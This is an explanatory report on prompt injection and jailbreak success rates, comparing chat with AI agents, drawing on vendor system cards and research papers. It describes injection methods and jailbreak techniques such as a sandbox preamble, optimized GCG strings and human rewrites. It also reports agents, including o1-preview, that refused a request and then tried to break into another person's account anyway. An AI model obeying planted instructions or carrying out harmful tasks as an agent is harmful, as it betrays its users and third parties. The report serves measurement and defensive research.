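# Attack Success Rates of Prompt Injection in Chat and in AI Agents

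## What is prompt injection, and what does an attack success rate count?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker writes text to make the model follow instructions against the wishes of the people it should obey. The attacker can type this text into a chat window or put it in an email, web page or file that the model opens while doing another task. Researchers and AI companies track the danger with an attack success rate (ASR), which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted, under a stated rule for what counts as success.

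In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, abandoned a translation task because the passage to translate contained an instruction to do something else. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a program inserts a visitor's input into a database command without proper safeguards, so a visitor who types a fragment of code can get the database to execute it. Developers were building GPT-3 products in much the same way, by joining a user's text to a prewritten prompt.

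Five months later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker doesn't need access to the victim's chat. They planted instructions in material that a model was likely to retrieve, and the attack worked against real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, as well as their own test applications. They argued that processing retrieved outside text resembles running a stranger's code.

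### One stream of text

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Several parties contribute to this sequence. In OpenAI's scheme, the system message comes from OpenAI, the developer message from whoever built the application, the user message from the user, and the tool message from a program the model has called, such as a search engine. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), a guide for people who run the company's gpt-oss models themselves, shows how these messages fit together. Each message directly follows the last, and special tokens mark where it starts and ends and set off a header that names its role.

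Databases have a firm fix for a similar attack, SQL injection. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command and the visitor's input separately, and the database never treats the input as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but the following April he added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that this is because a model has no inherent distinction between data and instruction, and only ever predicts the next token. This explanation was still the common one in June 2026, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). The NCSC thinks a complete fix may never arrive.

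Developers try to train models to make this distinction. The instruction hierarchy is a ranking of message sources by trust, combined with training to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), ranking system messages first, user messages second and tool results last. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on artificial cases. A model that ignored all lower-ranked instructions would be safer but close to useless, since most of what users type is instructions. The model therefore learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with the higher-ranked ones, such as a user asking a car-sales bot to speak Spanish. When they conflicted, it learned to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed.

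OpenAI has since inserted the developer between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the updated rule as a procedure. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the responses acceptable to the $i$-th role, counting down from system to tool. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if that set is not empty} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

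Suppose the rule is that a model ignores a lower-ranking instruction only when it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. If the developer requires valid JSON, a rigid data format, the model would ignore a web page's instruction to reply in ordinary prose, because no response could satisfy both. But the rule would let it follow an instruction on the page to add a link to a shop, because valid JSON can include a link. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, closes that gap by giving tool messages and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some, as when a user asks an agent to follow the setup steps in a file.

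All of this is learned behavior, and it can fail in odd ways. Willison describes experiments in which researchers studied role confusion, where a model misjudges the source of text because of how the text is written. When the researchers reworded attacks to look less like what the model expects from a given role, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, even though both versions meant the same thing to a human reader.

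### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct prompt injection, the user types the attack in the chat to override the system's or developer's instructions. Wallace and colleagues give a harmless example from their training data. The system message contains an instruction to identify the main verbs in some sentences. The user then writes that the model is now a greeting bot and should output only a cowboy's hello. The model should list the verbs in the user's message, and the injection succeeds if it outputs the hello instead.

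In an indirect prompt injection, the attack is in content that the model reads through a tool. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI to research apartments that meet certain criteria. One listing contains text designed to make the AI pick that apartment regardless of what the user wants. If the attack works, the user gets a worse recommendation and may never learn why. The user is the victim here, not the attacker as in the greeting-bot case.

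A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. Wallace and colleagues note that a jailbreak may not contradict any earlier instruction, because it targets the model's training. If a shop's chatbot has been told never to offer discounts, a customer who talks it into one has carried out a direct injection, even though a discount isn't dangerous. A customer who gets the same chatbot to explain how to make a weapon has jailbroken it.

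People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote a post arguing that the two are different. But the security catalogs OWASP Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS list jailbreaking under prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. The distinction also depends partly on how the system is set up. Once a developer writes a safety policy into the system message, a jailbreak becomes another conflict between instructions of different rank.

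Companies also define the term differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, which excludes direct injection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks in a separate test and divides prompt injection into direct injection in chat and indirect injection in agents. A "prompt injection rate" from one company may therefore cover attacks that the other's does not.

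### Agents and surfaces

An agent is a model run in a loop in which it calls tools, reads the results and acts again. The weather example in OpenAI's format guide shows one turn of the loop. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a message addressed to a weather function, with the city filled in, and stops. The harness is the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools, instructions and permissions. It runs the function, appends the result to the text as a tool message and calls the model again on the full text. The model then answers the user or calls another tool.

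An inbox is a better place to hide an attack than a weather report, and the agent that reads the inbox may also have permission to send mail. Anthropic considers injection especially dangerous when a model can both access private data and take actions, because an attacker can then use those actions to steal the data.

The kind of environment in which an agent works is its surface, and Anthropic's tests distinguish four:

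- Coding: the agent reads and edits files and runs commands. An attack can sit in code that a programmer has imported from a public repository.
- Tool use: the agent calls functions for things like email or search, and the attack arrives in what they return.
- Computer use: the agent works through the screen, as a person would with a mouse and keyboard, and the attack is something on display.
- Browser use: the agent reads and operates web pages, either from screenshots or from the text of the page. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat's sidebar was open to instructions on a page even when human visitors could not see them.

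### What the rate counts

Testers usually build a set of scenarios, each with a task for the model, an environment and a goal for the attacker, and then attack each scenario several times. There are two natural ways to calculate the success rate. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

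Suppose a test has 10 scenarios with 10 attempts each, and 12 of the 100 attempts succeed, seven in one scenario and five in another. The attempt-level rate is 12%. The scenario-level rate is 20%, because at least one attempt succeeded in two of the ten scenarios. If the same 12 successes were spread over all ten scenarios, the attempt-level rate would still be 12%, but the scenario-level rate would be 100%. In general, with $n$ attempts on every scenario, the scenario-level rate is at least as high as the attempt-level rate and at most $n$ times as high.

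Real results are spread just as unevenly across scenarios. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, making 200 attempts per scenario. With the model's extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, the success rates were nearly equal, at 0.56% of attempts in coding and 0.54% in computer use. But the coding successes occurred in 13 of 40 scenarios, while all of the roughly 15 computer-use successes occurred in just one of 14. This suggests that the model is slightly vulnerable in many coding situations, while its weakness in computer use is concentrated in one.

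The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Anthropic's browser test allows 10 per scenario instead of 200, so its scenario counts are not directly comparable with the other two. Some testers fix the number of attempts and report success within k attempts, the probability that at least one of k tries on a scenario works. A combined attack, which joins several techniques in one text, is one attempt, while an ensemble attack runs several separate attacks on the same case, and the case counts as broken if any of them succeeds.

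Many papers report a robustness score, which is one minus the ASR. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.910 against known attacks on search and function-calling, so about 9% of them succeeded. The score depends on whether it counts tasks or individual attempts, which is easy to overlook. When Guo and colleagues had people attack GPT-5-Mini, the attackers broke 36.2% of 271 tasks, averaging about 33 attempts per task, so the paper reports the model's robustness as 63.8%. Only 1.5% of the individual attempts succeeded, so counting by attempt would give the same model a score of 98.5%.

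Testers also have to choose what counts as an attempt. For its browser test, Anthropic selected environments in which the agent always sees the attack. Someone who plants text on a public website cannot be sure that an agent will see it. A test that also counted visits where the agent never reached the text would give a lower rate for the same model.

An attack success rate also depends on whether the attacks come from a static benchmark or an adaptive attacker. A static benchmark is a fixed set of attacks written before testing begins. An adaptive attacker is a person or program that changes its attacks based on how the target behaves.

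### Who decides that an attack worked

The clearest way to judge whether an attempt succeeded is to use a program that checks the outcome, such as whether the email was sent or the secret number appears in the response. In Anthropic's browser test, a checker inside each environment does this. Guo and colleagues attached a short Python program to every task in their dataset, tested it on sample responses that should pass and others that should fail, and reviewed by hand those that passed this test. Relying on such programs narrowed the range of tasks. They left out jailbreaks because no such program can objectively determine whether a response is harmful.

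When an attack's success is harder to determine, testers often use another language model as the judge. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, a tutor's instructions contain the answer to a math problem, and a user tries to extract it. The tutor may give hints but not the final answer, and telling the two apart requires reading the response. Model judges make mistakes, which affect some rates more than others. A judge that wrongly counts one in a hundred failed attacks as a success adds at most one percentage point to the attempt-level rate. But over 200 attempts per scenario, if its errors are independent, the same judge will count about 87% of perfectly secure scenarios as broken. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem in its jailbreak test. It expects noisier results at high attack budgets because the grader, as well as the model, has to withstand every attack.

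People can also judge whether an attack succeeded by reading the transcript, which is slow but useful in some cases. With the apartment listing, a program can check which apartment the agent recommended, but a person who reads the agent's steps has a better chance of telling whether the agent chose it because of the planted text or because of the rent.

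## How much more often does injection succeed through an agent than through chat?

In OpenAI's tests, prompt injection succeeds far more often when the attack reaches an agent through a tool than when a user types it into a chat. The success rate was about 75 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, and very roughly 20 times as high for GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September. But the chat and agent tests use different tasks and different attacks, which may explain much of the gap.

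### OpenAI's direct and indirect tests

On August 3, 2026, OpenAI added two tests to the system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6. The attacker in both is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks by pitting it against other models. In the direct test, GPT-Red plays a user trying to get around a restriction in a higher-ranking message, such as the system message. In the indirect test, it controls content that a third-party tool returns and tries to make the agent do a task the user didn't ask for.

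GPT-Red can revise an attack after seeing how the target responds, but the final version must fit in a single message, and the scenario determines where that message goes. OpenAI divides the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the target, so the rate is attempt-level.

OpenAI's announcement of the attacker, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of the direct attacks, or one in 2,000. It failed on 3.77% of the indirect ones, about one in 27. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the cheaper models in the family did slightly better on the indirect test, with Terra failing on 3.32% and Luna on 2.94%.

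OpenAI ran the same tests on its next flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, so 0.01% and 0.21% succeeded, respectively.

| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Ratio | Range that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% | 75 | 68 to 84 |
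| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% | 21 | 14 to 43 |

The last column matters most for Astra. A score of 99.99% could be rounded from anything between 99.985% and 99.995%, so the unrounded failure rate in the test was between 0.005% and 0.015%. That makes the ratio uncertain by about a factor of three. Chance adds to the uncertainty, because at a true rate of 0.01%, a test with 10,000 attacks would produce one success on average but could easily produce none or two.

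But rounding can't explain why the ratio fell between the two models, because the ranges don't overlap. In the eight weeks between the two releases, the direct failure rate fell about fivefold and the indirect rate about eighteenfold. Agents had much more room for improvement than chat, which had little left.

A ratio like this can also make a small risk sound large. Astra's ratio of 21 compares a success rate of 0.21% through an agent, or about one in 480 attempts, with about one in 10,000 through chat. The 0.21% is more useful than the ratio to someone deciding whether to let an agent read email.

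The ratio can vary widely even between models with the same direct score. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, also resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. That would mean indirect attacks succeeded about 290 times as often. The indirect figure comes secondhand from a blog's reading of an OpenAI system card, and there is some reason to doubt it. The same article gives GPT-6 Luna 95.80%, lower than the 97.06% that GPT-5.6 Luna scored in August, although OpenAI wrote in September that GPT-6 Luna was substantially more robust than its predecessor. OpenAI updated both models in October, so the model or the test may have changed.

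### Why the ratio doesn't measure the effect of using an agent

OpenAI built the direct test from an updated version of its instruction hierarchy tasks, in which a higher-ranking message sets a rule and the attacker tries to get the model to break it. For example, the model might have to keep a password secret from a user who wants it. The indirect test uses scenarios like those in a public competition for attacks on agents. The model might have to summarize some emails without obeying an instruction in one of them to upload a file.

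These are different problems for the model. The system message contains the rule about the password, but the agent may have no specific rule about uploading files, so it has to work out that the instruction in the email isn't part of what the user wanted. OpenAI's policy of giving tool results no authority by default should make this easy when the agent can ignore every instruction in them. But users often want an agent to act on what it reads, and then it has to separate the instructions that belong to the task from the ones an attacker added.

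The attack texts also differ. In the role confusion experiments that Willison described, rewording the attack changed the success rate sixfold even though the channel stayed the same.

An unreliable grader could also produce a gap. OpenAI improved the grading in its direct test by removing ambiguities and making it harder for GPT-Red to score by fooling the grader instead of the model. It mentions no similar change to the indirect test. If the indirect grader wrongly counted three in every 100 failed attacks as successes, GPT-5.6 Sol's true failure rate on the indirect test would be about 0.8%, and the ratio would drop from 75 to about 16.

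Astra's result makes this unlikely. Such a grader would have given Astra a failure rate of about 3% even if it had resisted every attack, but Astra scored 0.21%. If OpenAI used the same grader for both models, and the grader errs about equally often on each, false successes account for at most about 0.2 percentage points of Sol's 3.77%. The gap is therefore mostly a real difference in how often attacks succeeded, though its cause remains unclear.

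The choice of indirect test matters even more. GPT-5.6 Sol has taken several, with very different results:

- It resisted essentially all of a fixed set of known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services.
- It failed on 9% of the known attacks on search and function calling.
- It failed on 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks.
- It followed planted instructions 52% of the time in a test where an agent on a browsing task comes across a message board.

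The message board is a simulation that OpenAI filled with instructions to do things like disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised the test to draw out bad behavior, so the 52% isn't a typical rate. Astra found the same board and sometimes engaged with it, but never followed the instructions. Dividing each of these indirect rates by the same 0.05% would give Sol a ratio from about zero to more than 1,000.

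Even the ranking of the models depends on the test. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna had the lowest failure rate against GPT-Red's indirect attacks but the highest, 10.3%, against the known attacks on search and function calling. Terra had the lowest rate against those known attacks, at 5.4%.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, after GPT-Red had broken nearly every earlier model it faced, so a low failure rate partly reflects how well that training worked for each kind of attack. OpenAI had already used weaker precursors of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.3. It says that a type of direct injection known as "Fake Chain-of-Thought" succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, which predates that training. The same model failed on about 35% of the known connector attacks and 58% of those on search and function calling. The comparison is uneven because it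 sets one especially effective direct attack against an average over many indirect ones. But an attacker who knew that direct attack would have had better odds in chat than the average attacker had through a tool.

The ratio fell from 75 to about 21 in eight weeks, which also suggests that using an agent doesn't multiply the danger by a fixed amount. If it did, the ratio should have stayed about the same, because Astra still reads tool results and acts on them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

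### What a controlled comparison would look like

To measure the effect of the channel, testers would have to hold everything else constant. They could run one model in one harness, with the same system message, tools and harmless user request, and deliver the same attack twice, once in the user's message and once in a tool result. The same program would check both outcomes.

The attacker's goal has to be something that the model must not do whether the attack text comes from the user or from a web page, such as revealing a code that the system message says to keep secret. Sending an email to a stranger is unsuitable because it is a failure only if the request came from the web page. If the user asked for it, the agent has done what it was told.

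With $n$ attack texts, let $b$ be the number that work only as tool results and $c$ the number that work only as user messages. The difference between the two success rates is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}.$$

Texts that work in both channels, or in neither, cancel out when one success rate is subtracted from the other. Suppose testers try 1,000 texts, of which 10 work in both channels, 30 only through the tool and 5 only in chat. The success rate is 4% through the tool and 1.5% in chat, a difference of 2.5 percentage points and a ratio of about 2.7. Because testers try every text in both channels, a batch of weak attacks can't lower only one of the rates.

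Where the attack texts were developed could still bias the result. An attacker who develops a text in chat will keep whatever works in a user message, and some of that may fail in a tool result. Testers could develop half of the attacks in each channel, try all of them in both, and report the two halves separately. If tool results were the weaker channel for both halves, it would be hard to attribute the finding to the texts' origin.

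This design would isolate the channel, but the question about agents is broader. OpenAI calls its two tests "direct (chat-based)" and "indirect (agentic)", and these labels combine two things that can occur separately. A customer can type an attack straight into a chat with a shop's agent that has the power to issue refunds. And a chatbot that can do nothing except answer questions can still read a poisoned web page. Separating the two factors takes four versions of the test:

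| | Attack in the user's message | Attack in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| The model only writes a reply | Ordinary direct injection | A chatbot summarizes a poisoned page |
| The model works in a loop and can act | A user attacks an agent | An agent meets a poisoned page during a task |

Comparing the columns shows the effect of the channel, and comparing the rows shows the effect of working as an agent. OpenAI's two published figures correspond roughly to the top left and bottom right cells, so both factors change between them. A 75-fold gap could come almost entirely from the channel, almost entirely from working as an agent, or from differences in tasks and training that this table leaves out.

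### How far the near-zero chat rate goes

A direct failure rate of 0.05% is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol resists the kind of attack GPT-Red makes. OpenAI tested the model on scenarios kept out of training, so it couldn't have memorized them. The company also checked that the model hadn't become robust just by refusing legitimate requests or doing less, and reports no loss in its normal abilities.

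But the model had been trained partly on attacks from this same attacker, so a different one might succeed more often. OpenAI partly accounted for this in its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, where half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker it hadn't used to generate training data.

An average can also hide a type of attack that succeeds far more often than the rest. OpenAI puts the success rate of Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol at "below 10%", which could mean 9% or a small fraction of 1%. That is consistent with the 0.05% average, but it doesn't rule out a much higher rate for these attacks. The single-message limit also leaves attacks spread over several messages untested. In a real conversation, a user can make a request, see the reply and build on it, gradually getting the model to accept things it would have rejected at the start.

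ChatGPT subscribers were also soon using a different model from the one tested. On August 6, three days after adding the direct and indirect tests to its system card, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, but kept its coding agent, Codex, and ChatGPT Work on the July version. The system card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports a perfect score against the known connector attacks, which are indirect, but gives no rate for direct injection. The chat figure therefore applies to the July version, which was used mainly as an agent after the update.

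A model that resists direct injection may still comply with dangerous requests. Only one direct injection in 2,000 succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports that in a test of fixed jailbreak prompts, the model refused only 5.8% of those in the high-risk biology category and 59% of those on cybersecurity. Attacker models had written these prompts to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that protect its products, so ordinary users would see very different rates.

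Astra did much better, refusing 97.3% of the biology prompts and 91.5% of the cybersecurity ones. But about one cybersecurity jailbreak in 12 still succeeded, even though the model resists 99.99% of direct injections. Newer models aren't always more resistant. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI found regressions in jailbreak resistance in the GPT-6.2 models it released in November, and partly fixed the problem by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests.

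## Do models carry out harmful requests as agents that they refuse in chat?

When a user openly asks an agent to do something harmful, the user is the attacker. The model has no hidden instruction to detect and only needs to refuse. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 12% of a set of harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. In tests from autumn 2026, models still refused less often when they had tools. The refusal rate fell by a few percentage points in leading commercial models, but by more than 80 points in one small open-weight model (which anyone can download).

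### The 2024 browser-agent study

In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) assembled 100 harmful tasks for an agent that operates a web browser and paired each with a chat version, changing the wording as little as they could. For example, one chat request is for an email that persuades someone to share their social security number, and the browser version adds a name and address to send it to. In 47 tasks, the harm is in the content, such as a phishing email. In the other 53, it is in what the agent does on a site, such as trying to guess the login for a private account. The researchers built 40 imitation websites so that most tasks couldn't affect real ones.

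GPT-4o also judged whether a model had attempted the harm. It produced some false positives and some false negatives, but the researchers thought these were too few to change the result. Without a jailbreak, the rate for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 4% in chat to 13% as an agent, a much smaller change than GPT-4o's.

The researchers then tried four jailbreaks on the tasks that each agent had refused:

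- a fixed opening passage telling the agent that it was in a sandbox and could do anything
- a string of characters that a program had optimized against smaller models, using a method called GCG
- a similar string that other researchers had found by random search and used to jailbreak GPT-4
- a rewrite of each task by some of the paper's authors

The table shows the percentage of the 100 tasks that each agent attempted. The jailbreak columns include tasks the agent already attempted when asked plainly, and the last column counts a task if any of the five approaches worked.

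| Model behind the agent | Plain request | Sandbox passage | GCG string | Random-search string | Human rewrite | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 94 | 89 | 82 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 95 | 85 | 74 | 99 | 100 |
| o1-mini | 24 | 25 | 35 | 30 | 84 | 87 |
| o1-preview | 13 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 63 | 66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 | 48 | 35 | 27 | 65 | 74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 | 37 | 30 | 22 | 70 | 75 |
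| Claude 3 Opus | 11 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 40 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 12 | 17 | 23 | 73 | 75 |

(The paper's introduction gives o1-preview's total as 68%, not 66%.)

Human rewriting worked best on every model. It raised the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 from 10% to 73%, while no automated method got past 23%. The comparison favors human rewriting, because people reworded each task individually while each automated method used one fixed text for all tasks. The study also has no chat results for these four jailbreaks, so the table shows that chat jailbreaks work on agents, but not that they work better there than in chat.

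Some of the agents refused and then acted anyway. The user asked o1-preview to answer a security question to get into another person's account. It apologized and declined several times, then clicked on the question to look for one it could answer. A refusal in chat normally ends the exchange, but this harness allowed up to ten steps and kept calling the model after it refused.

Some of the difference between chat and agent may come from asking more than once. If a model complied 12% of the time on each call, independently, it would comply at least once in ten calls about 72% of the time, which is close to GPT-4o's 74%. This estimate is crude because a model's replies to the same request are not independent, and the same calculation gives about 34% for o1-preview, compared with an actual rate of 13%.

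### Attempting a harmful task and completing it

The browser study counted attempts, while *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) also measured how well an agent did the harmful work. Its 110 basic tasks, such as finding a forger on the dark web and ordering a fake passport, each require two to eight simulated tools. Agents earn partial credit on a checklist written for each task, for steps such as calling the right functions in the right order or emailing the right address. The harm score is the average credit earned. A separate judge counts refusals.

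Harm scores and refusal rates can rank models differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini had almost the same harm score, 62.2% and 62.5%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 0.8% of the requests, while GPT-4o mini refused 22%. GPT-4o mini's overall score was still as high because it did better on the requests it accepted, scoring 77.5% against 62.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A model can also get a low harm score because it does the tasks badly. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 7.4%, partly because it refused three quarters of the requests and partly because it scored only 29.3% on those it accepted. It scored only 39.7% even on harmless versions of the tasks. A more capable model that refused just as often would do more harm.

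A jailbreak template written for chatbots, with small changes for tool use, cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate from 85.2% to 16.7%. On the harmful tasks it then accepted, the model scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82.0% on harmless tasks. Jailbreaks sometimes make models less capable in chat, but they mostly didn't in these agent tests.

Coding agents show a wider gap between attempting a harmful task and completing it. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Saha and colleagues found that putting a model inside a coding agent made jailbreaks succeed 1.6 times as often on average. The success rate reached about 75% in projects with several files, but at most a third of the malicious code ran as written.

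Andriushchenko and colleagues also wrote chat-only requests similar to their agent tasks. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests and 50.0% of the agent tasks. Three Claude models refused about seven percentage points more often in chat than as agents. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 44 tasks, which would make each Claude gap three tasks.

The jailbreak template widened the gap between refusal rates in chat and as an agent for two of the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% of the jailbroken requests in chat but 29.5% as an agent. Claude 3 Haiku, by contrast, refused more as an agent (90.9%) than in chat (72.7%).

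### Claude's refusal rates in 2026

Anthropic tests its models on harmful requests in chat, in its coding agent Claude Code and in computer use. The July 2026 figures below are for the models without the extra safeguards that protect Anthropic's products.

| Model | Harmless responses in chat | Malicious Claude Code requests refused | Malicious computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 89.00% | 93.75% |
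| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 90.25% | 85.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 92.37% | 84.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 89.42% | 81.70% |

Every model does worse as an agent. Opus 5 fails on 3.66% of the chat requests and 11% of the Claude Code ones, about three times the rate. But the requests differ between the settings, so the table can't show that tools caused the difference. The chat prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The Claude Code test runs 61 malicious prompts ten times each, all involving cyber misuse such as malware. The 112 computer-use tasks cover surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale.

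The chat and agent tests are also scored differently. The chat tests count a response as harmless if it didn't help with the harm, even if the model steered the user to something safer instead of refusing, while the agent tests count refusals. Anthropic also found that the system prompt on its consumer site raised Opus 5's rate of harmless responses in chat to 98.54%, so the system prompt can matter as much as the choice among these four models.

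A model that refuses more malicious requests can also help with less legitimate work. Sonnet 5 refused the largest share of malicious Claude Code requests, but it helped with only 91.55% of the legitimate security work in the same test. Opus 5 refused slightly fewer of the malicious requests and helped with 99.82% of the legitimate work.

Whether an agent refuses also depends on the kind of harmful task. Anthropic asked its agents to run a social media campaign to suppress voting, and another to inflame divisions within a country. The finished models refused both, so the company had to use versions with reduced safety training to measure how capable the models were.

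### Tests that match the requests

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same AgentHarm requests and changed the setting one part at a time. Refusal rates fell in all eight, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points, once the models had tools and were told to use them.

Refusals dropped most in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. It refused 94.1% of the requests in plain chat and 96.3% when the researchers added an agent system prompt but no tools. When they made the tools visible but told the model to answer in words, it refused 55.1%, or 39.5% if the system prompt still urged it to call tools. When they ordered it to call the tools, it refused 9.6%.

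Across the eight models, the agent system prompt had little consistent effect by itself. The drop came from the tools and the instruction to use them, and its size varied a lot. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 99.8% to 79.4%, and Google's Gemma 4 12B from 93.5% to 78.0%.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. They wrote requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and named specific tools in the tool version. With ordinary wording, the five open-weight models made unsafe tool calls on 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat.

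This measure leaves out requests that a model accepts in chat but doesn't act on with tools, and the paper's other figures suggest there were many. Gemma 3 27B failed to refuse 36.7% of all harmful requests in chat but made an unsafe tool call on only 17.2%. Mistral 7B and Command R 7B show the same pattern. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, because a model can answer harmfully in words without calling a tool. Still, the result supports the claim that a chat refusal doesn't guarantee a safe agent more strongly than the claim that tools make every model more harmful overall.

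Command R had the lowest rate, 10%, but it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Like Gemini 1.0 Pro on AgentHarm, it looks safer than it would if it were better at using tools.

A third matched test included commercial models. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests that came with an image, such as a picture of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. In one condition, the models could use tools to zoom in, read text, label objects or run code on the image. On average, they failed to refuse 5.7 percentage points more often with the tools than without them. The failure rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4.

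These tools are harmless, and the harmful result is a written answer. The study therefore shows that using tools can weaken refusal even when the model takes no harmful action. It didn't measure how often the same commercial models would carry out a harmful action that they had refused to describe.

### Why refusal weakens

Kumar and colleagues suggested that refusal training doesn't fully carry over to agents because developers teach refusal mostly with short chat requests. They tested part of this idea in the version published the next year, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025), by giving the models dummy tools for tasks such as sending email, without the browser harness. The models refused about as reliably as in chat, and the researchers concluded that safety training already covered simple function calls but not the full work of an agent.

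The drop that Rodríguez and colleagues found with visible tools seems to contradict this, but they used mostly different models and, in the condition with the largest drop, explicitly ordered the model to make the tool call. Their analysis of the models' internal activity is more informative. They could tell from this activity whether a request was harmful about as well with tools as without them, but with tools the signal had to be much stronger before the model refused. This is consistent with models having learned to recognize harm in general but to refuse mainly in conversation.

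Gupta and colleagues restored the refusal signal to its chat level while models were using tools. In most of the models, this prevented only a minority of unsafe calls, and usually did so because the model stopped calling tools altogether. A system prompt with explicit safety rules worked better in some models. It cut Gemma's rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3 14B's rate fell only from 63% to 39%.

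Claude's results also suggest that refusal can improve in one setting without improving in the other. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, refusals of malicious computer-use tasks rose by 12 points, while the rate of harmless responses in chat fell by about one point. All of this is what one would expect if models learn to refuse in chat and as agents partly separately, though it isn't direct evidence of what was in any model's training data.

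A second explanation is that an agent reads so much material that it loses track of the harmful request. Kumar and colleagues tested this by putting a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request, and only Gemini complied more often. Takehi and colleagues, however, found a pattern that supports this explanation. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common as the model made more tool calls. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced the failure rate by 7.6% on average.

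The two findings are compatible because the material was in different places relative to the request. The Wikipedia page came before the request, so the request was still right before the answer. Tool results come between the request and the answer. This separation, not the total length, may be what matters.

The link between the number of tool calls and the failure rate is weaker evidence than the repetition test. A model that is going to refuse is unlikely to keep zooming in on the picture, so the extra calls could be a result of compliance. The content of the tool results didn't seem to matter much. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, the failure rate was 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for the real tool.

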